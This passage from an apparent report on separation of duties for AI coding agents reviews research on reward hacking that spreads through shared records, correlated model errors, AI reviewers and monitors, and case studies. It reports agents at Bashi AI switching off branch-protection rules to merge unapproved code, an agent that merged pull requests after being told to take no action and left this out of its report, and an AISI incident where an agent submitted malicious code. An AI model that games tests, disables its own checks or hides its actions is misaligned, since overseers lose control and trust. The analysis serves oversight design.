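| A mixture | 79% | 78% |
| No reviewers the authors suggested | 67% | 61% |

These data are observational, and editors may use authors' suggestions more often for certain kinds of manuscript, so Acuna and colleagues also compared reviewers of the same manuscript. They scored recommendations on a scale that rises one point at each step from reject to major revision, minor revision and accept. Across all manuscripts, author-suggested reviewers were 0.36 points more favourable than those the editor had found. Within the same manuscript, the gap was still 0.22 points, so differences between manuscripts can't explain all of it.

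The comparison can't show which reviewer was right. An author may suggest someone who understands an unusual method better than the reviewer the editor chose. But the editors, who knew which reviewers the authors had suggested, rated those reviewers' reports slightly worse.

Authors could also name reviewers they did not want. Editors seldom invited these people, but in 42 manuscripts that allowed a comparison, the opposed reviewers were 0.80 points harsher than the editor's other choices. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that authors can predict who will object to their work. The bank should therefore worry about an AI agent's power to exclude reviewers as well as to name them. An agent that can't pick Priya might still exclude Mei by making her a co-author.

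Editors may partly correct for lenient reviewers. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that reviewers suggested by authors were more favourable than others in all three journals it examined, whether or not authors knew who their reviewers were. In two of the journals, the other reviewers' recommendations predicted the final decision better, which suggests that editors gave them more weight. The bank's approval software, however, gives every approval equal weight, regardless of who arranged it.

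### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

With AI agents, an approval can also influence the next maker who sees it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the test, or cheat by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

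Vaid found that only 7% of AI agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of earlier submissions. Software had marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Describing the approval process also increased cheating. Among agents that had not seen any cheating, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence.

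At the bank, approved changes stay in the code, where later AI agents read them, so one careless approval could teach many makers what passes review. Withdrawing the approval helps only partly. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Another experiment replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer used the same model as the makers, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but approved only one of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can catch its own model's misconduct when the rule is clear and the violation is visible in the code. It is weaker evidence about subtle faults that neither maker nor reviewer recognises.

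After the rejections, 59 of the 172 AI agents that saw the cheats still cheated. This 34% is hard to interpret because all of them had seen a cheat, and the rate among agents that hadn't seen one varied widely with the instructions. Vaid got clearer evidence from experiments that changed only the label on the same code. Most AI agents in those experiments copied a cheat marked "rejected". A rejected version can still show a maker how to pass the test. After a serious refusal, the bank could give the work to a fresh AI agent that hasn't seen the rejected code. Vaid hasn't tested this directly, but a fresh agent given only its predecessor's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat.

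Warnings worked much better before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20% of AI agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. So a reviewer who spots a fault should be able to alert everyone before a colleague's approval goes into the record.

The results may not apply to all AI agents. Four-fifths of the agents Vaid tested used gpt-5.6-luna, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

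The experiments also do not measure bargaining between a maker and a reviewer, because the AI reviewer gained nothing by approving a cheat. Open encouragement did not increase cheating among makers. When the cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 AI agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. They seem to have learned from the record without persuasion. Two AI agents that repeatedly review each other's work would have more to offer each other, and a test of collusion would have to give them the chance to bargain.

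### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked why a team of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

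The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all AI agents, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team built the software than when a single AI agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another.

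Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's part before the programmer could mark it finished. They tried giving every programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review each other, and sending everything to the project manager. They also told reviewers in some teams to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

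In the records of the runs, AI agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would deal with a problem if they were alone may leave it to others when they are in a group. These three behaviours may explain why teams and single agents performed differently. They statistically accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task.

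Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. Across the five models, teams with a safety lead caught about 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the ordinary team, while a single agent caught about 24 points more. Adding a written safety specification to the safety lead arrangement raised the gain to about 32 points. This combination was also the most reliable arrangement on the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for one model.

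The safety lead improves responsibility but doesn't separate duties, because it can rewrite any file and can't independently review its own changes. The bank could name a lead to test the whole payments change and still require approval from two outside reviewers. It should also tell those reviewers that the lead's work doesn't replace theirs, or they may leave the checking to the lead.

The study is limited in that all the AI agents were Claude models, another Claude model classified their behaviour, and each team's members used the same model. The researchers also used a single AI agent's choice as the standard for good behaviour, which is reasonable for measuring a gap but doesn't show that the single agent chose well.

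Reviewers can also miss a problem because each sees only part of it. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records into pieces that looked harmless separately. A later AI agent could join the pieces and propose sending the full record somewhere it wasn't allowed to go. The checking software let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions when it checked the pieces one at a time, and none when it checked them together. The system completed 459 of 480 permitted actions in both cases.

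Zhang and colleagues built these cases to isolate the effect, not to measure how common it is. When language models wrote the messages themselves, a later AI agent recovered and proposed to send prohibited information in only 3 of 60 pairs of runs. Still, the result shows a danger in assigning reviewers separately to each small change. An AI agent could submit a new retry timer on Monday, a different error code on Tuesday and a change to the transfer queue on Wednesday. Three different pairs of careful reviewers could each approve one change without anyone noticing that the combined changes would pay customers twice. The bank should give related changes to the same pair of reviewers or have someone review their combined effect.

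### How often two models make the same mistake

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches some errors that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. In another collection, with 349 models, two wrong models gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random.

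Models tended to share more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A bank that bought AI reviewers from these two companies might have wrongly assumed that their reviews were independent.

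*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern in law. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. This suggests a rule for the bank under which one well-founded objection stops a change, even if several other AI reviewers approve it. The rule would also produce more false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

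Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked more directly at cases where two models both accept a false claim. They tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false statements. They read the models' answers and also used probes, which are simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

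The formula for correlated misses shows why the gain is so small. Suppose each model accepts a false claim 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept it 9.8% of the time, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate drops to 15%, both accept the claim only 6.8% of the time. Choosing a more accurate second reviewer can therefore reduce shared misses more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

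This weakens the case for always pairing AI reviewers from different suppliers. In the pairs Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The bank would do better to test particular pairs on past payments changes with known faults, count how many faults both models miss, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates its model.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The bank could ask two AI reviewers whether a change can ever resend a completed transfer and, separately, whether it never can. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one,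 as they would if they shared a confident misunderstanding of the payments network.

### When a model judges a related model

An AI reviewer can favour a related maker because the two make the same errors, without any loyalty between them. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, so a wrong answer was marked correct if the judge had given it too. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. Gorbett and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models preferred their own text, a tendency called self-preference.

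The judges made the opposite mistake with models more accurate than themselves, marking those models' correct answers as wrong on questions the judges had got wrong. A weak AI reviewer at the bank might likewise approve a related model's faulty change and refuse a better model's correct one. Its mistaken refusals would then be escalated to the duty manager.

These figures come from grading multiple-choice questions, where a judge only has to compare two answers. A code reviewer can run tests and trace what a program does, which might expose a mistake that both models would make from memory. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment did far better than the figures on shared errors might suggest, but it was looking for a forbidden shortcut. A double payment caused by a false assumption about the network could be much harder to spot.

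### Whether two AI agents give weaker assurance than two people

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, set out a research agenda based on interviews with experts in industry, government and civil society. They argue that having one AI agent review another's actions provides "weaker security guarantees than if using separate humans". Two agents with similar training are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations use human review, limits built into hardware, and mathematical proofs of software as their main safeguards, rather than AI agents reviewing each other.

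They argue this point without measuring it, and none of the experiments above had two AI agents and two people review the same changes. The closest comparison comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For people, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. The difference is large and supports the argument about blind spots, although the people and the models answered different questions, GPT-4o is an old model, and a forecasting error isn't the same as a missed fault.

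However, assurance also depends on how often each reviewer misses a fault. The table below uses the forecasting correlations as rough stand-ins, with 0.2 for people, and invented miss rates:

| Pair of reviewers | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 10% | 2.8% |
| Two AI agents | 10% | 7.9% |
| Two more accurate AI agents | 3% | 2.3% |

If people and AI agents are equally accurate, the pair of AI agents lets through almost three times as many faults as the pair of people. If the AI agents are accurate enough, they can do slightly better than the people despite their shared errors. The claim by Gekker and colleagues is therefore a sound default, but it doesn't hold for every pair. A supplier who wants to rebut it should show how often both AI agents miss the same fault, not just how accurate each one is.

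Human review is also reliable only under certain conditions. In Gujarat, human auditors falsely passed 29% of readings while the plants chose and paid them. Two people picked by the maker could well give the bank less assurance than two AI agents drawn by someone else. Gekker and colleagues also warn that people who must approve large numbers of requests from AI agents will tire and start approving them without proper scrutiny.

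Pairing one person with one AI agent might avoid some of the shared errors, but only if the person judges the change before reading the agent's verdict.

### The channel that experiments have not varied

Of the AI agent's three routes of influence, reviewer assignment has the best evidence. Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, although they changed how auditors were paid and checked at the same time. All of the evidence, however, comes from studies of people. To test AI agents, researchers would let some agents choose their reviewers, assign reviewers to the rest at random, and plant known faults in both groups' work.

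Zhang and colleagues ran the nearest test of identity claims. They varied whether an action was really permitted and, separately, whether an untrusted message claimed authority for it. Real permission strongly affected whether the action went ahead. The false claims changed the result by less than 10 percentage points, because the system checked permission against a trusted policy. At the bank, a note saying "checked with Priya" would similarly achieve little if the software looked up her approval itself. But the experiment assumed that no attacker could alter the trusted policy. It also didn't test an AI agent that approves through Priya's own account, which would make the record the software relies on wrong.

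The escalation path is the channel that no experiment seems to have varied. Srinivasan and colleagues came closest when they required programmers to report any safety concern to the project manager, which did not reliably close the gap. Nobody compared destinations for a refused or unanswered request, or let the maker influence where it went.

The bank could run such an experiment on a test copy of its payments software. It would plant double-payment faults in a set of changes, let each request pass the 24-hour limit, and randomly send half the requests to the duty manager and half to two specialists who had not seen them. In a second round, the AI agent could choose when to submit. The bank could then compare how many faults the duty manager and the specialists missed, and check whether the agent's timing sent more faults to whichever missed more.

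## Records from deployed coding agents and AI reviewers

Companies already let AI agents write changes, request reviews and sometimes approve changes, and the platforms that store their code log each step. These logs show what happens to review rules when agents control the accounts and settings that the rules depend on. But companies didn't assign these roles at random, so the logs can't establish what a different reviewer would have caught.

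Most of these records come from GitHub, a platform where teams store code and review changes to it. A team usually keeps the official version of its code on a branch called main. A developer makes changes on a separate branch, then opens a pull request, which is a request to merge them into main. Branch protection settings block the merge until the pull request meets certain conditions. Two common conditions are a required number of approvals from accounts other than the author's and a required check, an automatic test that must pass.

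### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, which builds software for credit funds to analyse borrowers' documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a firm protects its clients' data. SOC 2 doesn't prescribe review by a second person, but Bashi AI chose to offer such reviews as evidence that it controlled changes to its code. Manji then tested that evidence on all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of Manji's own AI agents.

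The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. One scheduled the work and merged finished changes, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and relayed approvals, and others wrote code. None of the agents had its own GitHub account, so they used Manji's, which could approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection.

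Manji linked 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) to AI agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Manji inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests. Transcripts were available for 342 of the inferred cases, and in 330 of them an agent had issued the command that opened the pull request.

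### A perfect record with 71 doubtful approvals

For each merge, Manji used GitHub's records to recompute whether two things were true beforehand:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the exact revision that the team merged, and that approval still stood.
2. The latest run of the required check on that revision had finished and passed.

GitHub is supposed to enforce both conditions, but recomputing them catches merges made while someone had switched enforcement off. Manji excluded 63 pull requests opened by a bot that updates third-party code.

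Until 27 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. From 3 October, enforcement stayed on and all 263 merges into main met them. However, the transcripts show that for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account.

| Account that opened the pull request | Account whose approval counted | Merges |
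|---|---|---|
| Manji's, used by AI agents | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's, with signs of AI agent work | Manji's, used by an AI agent | 57 |
| An engineer's, without such signs | Manji's, used by an AI agent | 14 |

The proportion is much higher for the engineers' own pull requests. They opened 78 of the 263, and an AI agent supplied the only valid approval for 71 of those 78, or 91%. In at least 57 cases, AI agents had also helped write the change. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

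Manji had set up the workflow this way, so the AI agents weren't evading the rule. An AI agent examined each engineer's change, confirmed that its tests had passed, and submitted the approval. Sometimes it relayed Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to it. Manji kept no record of who decided each time, so nobody can now establish which of the 71 approvals reflected a human decision.

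The other 192 merges aren't proof of human review either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. In 185 of them, the engineers were also reviewing work directed by Manji, their manager, which would be a weakness in any review system, even one without AI.

### Rules that the AI agents could switch off

Any AI agent using Manji's account could also change the settings that were meant to control it. On 25 September, one agent applied the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another lifted the rule for administrators, merged nine pull requests with the help of its sub-agents, and restored the rule. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during emergency security work that the team had logged, scripts lifted the rule for administrators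 just before a merge and restored it immediately afterwards.

In the five days to 2 October, 17 changes entered main or the live product this way without the required evidence. Someone approved 13 of them afterwards, but four never received approval. Manji describes these as deliberate exceptions, but anyone who checked the settings a minute before or after one of these merges would have found the rule in force. GitHub shows only the current settings, and Bashi AI's subscription didn't include programmatic access to the audit log. Manji therefore had to reconstruct the history from transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days, and from a change log that AI agents had helped to write.

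That log was wrong at least once. On 1 October, with enforcement off, a merge script was the only safeguard. After someone reran a failed test, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check, and treated everything as having passed. It merged four pull requests, and the log recorded all four as passing, but three had failed the required check and the fourth had no run of it that started before the merge. The team has since changed the script to read the result of the required check.

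On 14 October, an AI agent merged pull requests into branches that the protection didn't cover. AI agents had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below it, with only the bottom one based on main. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. The agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting at the top and merging each into the branch of the one below. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven had changed since the engineer approved them. Tests on the six changed versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges.

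Bashi AI's rule allowed the seven merges because it covered only main and the live product. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the bottom pull request, GitHub cancelled the earlier approval, and the engineer had to approve again before the change could enter main, so the final check worked. But the history attributes the seven merges to the technical lead, although an AI agent planned and carried them out. It also can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the eight parts.

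Written instructions did little to limit what the AI agents could do. In August, Manji told one of them to research a question, report back and take no action. The agent merged two pull requests and opened a third, and didn't disclose this in its report. After mistakes like this, the team wrote corrections into files for later AI agents to read. Of 45 such corrections, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as text.

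### What the engineers checked

Manji also surveyed the two engineers about what their approvals meant. One answered 3 out of 5 when asked whether they read and understood every changed line, and the other answered 4. The first engineer used AI agents to read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post them. This engineer was often unsure whether a colleague or an AI agent had prepared a pull request, and answered 2 on that question.

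Both engineers said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code. For example, one found that a test that had passed in the official check failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. Rereading the code added little, and approving an unchanged version again took almost no effort. The bank could therefore ask Priya to run a duplicate transfer through each payments change as well as read it. Checking an AI agent's list of findings is a weaker test, because the reviewer may never look for what the agent missed.

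One of the engineers also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. An AI agent or Manji then merged both through the lead's account before anyone had fixed the figure. Manji recommends that reviewers request changes instead, because that blocks the merge.

### Who acted and who decided

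Suppose the bank's log shows Priya approving a payments change at 14:10. She may have read the change and approved it herself, or read it and told an AI agent to submit her approval. Or an AI agent may have assessed the change and approved it while she was at lunch. The log would be the same in all three cases because it records only which account submitted the approval.

GitHub's records can show which account approved a change, which revision it approved, when, and whether the tests had passed by then. Transcripts can also show that an AI agent issued the approval command. But separation of duties depends on someone weighing the change and choosing to accept it, and even a perfect log of actions can't show whether that happened. A note from the AI agent can't show it either, so Manji wants the decision to arrive through a channel that AI agents can't use, such as an account whose credentials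 only the person deciding holds.

A first step is to give AI agents their own accounts, as another software project did in October 2026 after finding the same problem. A separate account alone doesn't stop an agent's approvals from counting, though, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji suggests listing only people in the code-owners file, which names who is responsible for each part of the code, and requiring an approval from someone on that list. AI agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. The bank's equivalent of this file would be the approver list.

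Manji also proposes that only people be able to change protection settings, that every change leave a record, and that teams rerun the two-part test on a schedule. These proposals follow closely from the failures, but Bashi AI hadn't tried most of them. Its AI agents were still using the lead's account three days after the study ended.

The study covers one company, three people and only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the AI agents, chose which incidents to record, managed both survey respondents and wrote the paper with help from Claude. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show how common such approvals are elsewhere. But one company is enough to support the main finding, that a flawless approval record can fail to show who or what made the decision.

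### Copilot approvals that count

At Bashi AI, an AI agent's approval counted because it looked like a person's. GitHub now offers an open version of the same thing. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), its AI reviewer, Copilot, can supply an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires. The feature entered public preview on 1 September with several safeguards:

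- Copilot's approvals are off by default.
- Administrators of an enterprise or an organisation can keep them off for every repository below.
- A repository's administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve.
- If someone adds new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does for a person's.

Copilot assesses whether each pull request is ready, but its assessment counts as an approval only if an administrator has turned that feature on.

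These safeguards let the bank keep Copilot away from the payments code, but they don't address whether Copilot is independent of the maker. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve those too. If it may, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. GitHub is stricter with people; as Manji notes, someone who asks its coding agent to write a change can't give a required approval for it.

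Since October, scripts have been able to request a Copilot review and set its effort level (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). An AI agent that requests its own review could therefore influence how thorough that review is. A November update lets programs manage Copilot's review settings for anything from a single repository to a whole enterprise (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). If these include the switch for approvals, an AI agent with an administrator's credential could turn on its own reviewer, much as Bashi AI's agents turned off the approval rule. The bank should set a fixed effort level for reviews of payments changes and withhold administrator credentials from AI agents.

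Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026) reports that a second September update lets Copilot mark its own review comments as resolved. The article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. Some teams, including Bashi AI, block a merge until every comment is resolved. If the report is right, Copilot could lift that block without a person agreeing that the problem was gone.

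Until GitHub stopped combining approvals across pull requests (GitHub, 2023), someone could merge into a protected branch without an approved pull request. Teams can now require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to add code. A reviewer who has already approved can meet this requirement by approving again, so GitHub advises teams worried about unapproved additions to also cancel old approvals.

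Removing a reviewer's objection can be easier than getting an approval. According to documentation for an older server edition of GitHub, if a reviewer who has requested changes isn't available, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review. Coding agents usually need this permission. An agent at the bank could wait until Mei went on leave, then dismiss her objection to its change. The change would still need the required approvals, but the objection from the only person who had found a fault would no longer block it.

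Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* for GitHub instead uses a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the strictest one applies. The software reads the policy from the repository's default branch, normally main, so an AI agent can't loosen the rules for a change by editing the policy in the same pull request. The agent could still propose the looser policy first and the risky change later, so the bank's two control officers should approve edits to this file too.

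### Auto-review and approval fatigue

OpenAI has replaced the human reviewer for a different kind of decision. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, it asks the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that these requests can make people less safe. Some users get tired and approve commands they don't understand. Others switch the restrictions off or write exceptions that cover almost anything. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets the agent run nearly any program it writes.

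With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent decides on requests to act outside the sandbox, instead of the user. OpenAI reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person therefore had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

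Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved, so it rarely interrupts work that users had accepted. The rate can't show that the approvals were right, since they also argue that users often approve requests without understanding them. A rate this high could come from a careful reviewer of mostly harmless requests or from one that approves nearly everything.

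Tests with planted dangers are more informative. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an AI agent went too far, for instance by weakening security or deleting data. It refused 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions tried to make the AI agent run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload files. If all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct and Auto-review caught 90% of dangerous requests there too, it missed about one dangerous request per 10,000 actions. That may be acceptable for a developer's experiments, but a company whose AI agents take a million actions a week would face almost 80 misses a week.

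According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. The software stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

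The second limit matters because any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. If the reviewer missed 10% of dangerous requests and judged each attempt independently, three attempts would give an AI agent a 27% chance of getting one through. An agent that mixed in harmless requests could make ten attempts before the second limit stopped it, which would raise the chance to 65%. The real chances are probably lower, because a reviewer that refuses an action once tends to refuse it again. Still, the bank should stop a payments change after one serious refusal and pass it to a person.

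In OpenAI's Auto-review, the coding agent can't choose its reviewer, because the user or the company sets that in the configuration. The agent can still influence the decision, since the reviewer reads its messages to the user, its commands and their results. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee and wasn't designed to catch an AI agent that hides its intentions.

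Auto-review also examines only requests to leave the sandbox. If the bank kept its approver list in the same folder as the payments code, an AI agent could edit its copy without triggering a review. Auto-review would run only when the agent later asked to send the edited list to the bank's servers, and by then the edit might be one line among hundreds.

### AI review inside OpenAI

OpenAI has used AI reviewers on finished code for longer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that an AI reviewer examines every pull request in the company. When it comments on a pull request, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With this access, an earlier model found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

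These first-hand accounts describe a reviewer that comments, but Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) describes one that can block. The piece, a brief summary of an article in The New Stack, reports that every engineer's pull request now also goes through an AI security review that can stop a merge without human intervention. The power to block raises fewer concerns about separation of duties than the power to approve, because it adds a party who can refuse a change, whereas a reviewer that can approve may take the place of a person. But someone must decide disputed blocks, and if the maker can choose that person, it regains some of the influence it lost.

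The AI reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes much of the code. Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether the model learns to avoid its own checks. They acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. This happened with 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written ones. OpenAI considers these results similar and takes them as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much. The gap could also mean that the reviewer is somewhat worse at judging its own model's code, or only that the two kinds of pull request differ.

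In another test, the reviewer found a larger share of known faults in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. Blind spots shared by Codex and the reviewer could explain both results, though Codex's faults may simply be harder to find. The test would also have understated any shared blind spots, because it included only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, which excluded any that all of OpenAI's models miss.

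Another danger is that people stop checking code themselves. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the AI reviewer to verify code, and that they might assume its approval made code safe to release. OpenAI tracks how many faults still get through, and Trębacz said the problem wasn't yet prominent.

### Wider coverage and weaker independence

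The best argument for AI reviewers is that the realistic alternative is often a hurried person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year, and that its customers say many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that used Codex to write every line of a product, in about a tenth of the time the team estimated it would have taken by hand. People can't closely read code produced at that rate in the time they used to have for review. Manji cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that most of the AI-generated pull requests they studied had received no human review.

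AI reviewers read everything, and quickly. According to InfoQ (2026), a review by Anthropic's tool takes about 20 minutes on average, and the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. The tool found something to report in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, the changes a tired person is most likely to skim. That version of the tool commented on changes but didn't approve them. The market has kept growing, and in November Anthropic launched another set of review agents, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

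These figures come from the product's own supplier, and more comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults. Anthropic also says that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but engineers may leave a wrong comment unmarked if checking it takes too long. Trębacz described dismissing comments from OpenAI's reviewer and realising only after an hour's work that they were right. Cloudflare's first, simpler attempt produced vague suggestions and reported errors that didn't exist. The company now has up to seven specialised AI reviewers give each change a first pass.

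Whether an AI reviewer helps depends on whether it joins the human reviewers or replaces one. In the earlier example, two people each miss 10% of faults, and 2.8% get past both. If the bank adds an AI reviewer that can block a change and the people stay as careful as before, fewer faults will get through. But if they trust the AI and relax, so that each misses 20%, then 7.2% will get past both, assuming the same correlation between their mistakes. The AI reviewer must then catch at least 61% of those faults to bring the total back to 2.8%. Catching that many will be harder if the reviewer is the same model that wrote the code.

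The bank should therefore let AI reviewers comment on and block changes to the payments code, but still require two approvals from people. For a spelling correction in a help page, an AI approval may be better than one from a person who clicks without checking, as long as the record names the AI reviewer.

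## Case reports of false reviewers and failed escalation

Logs like those at Bashi AI, where AI agents shared the technical lead's account, show which account approved a change. Investigators who reconstruct a single failure can often also find out who was using an account, what that user told the reviewers, and why the reviewers believed it. In one recent case, an AI agent invented people to support its code. In another, researchers posed as other researchers to review their own papers. The oldest case is the most informative about escalation. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid enormous bets for two and a half years while one department after another asked him to explain his trades.

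### An AI agent that invented supporters for its code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks.

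In 10 of the runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence of actions, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project as a roundabout way of completing its task.

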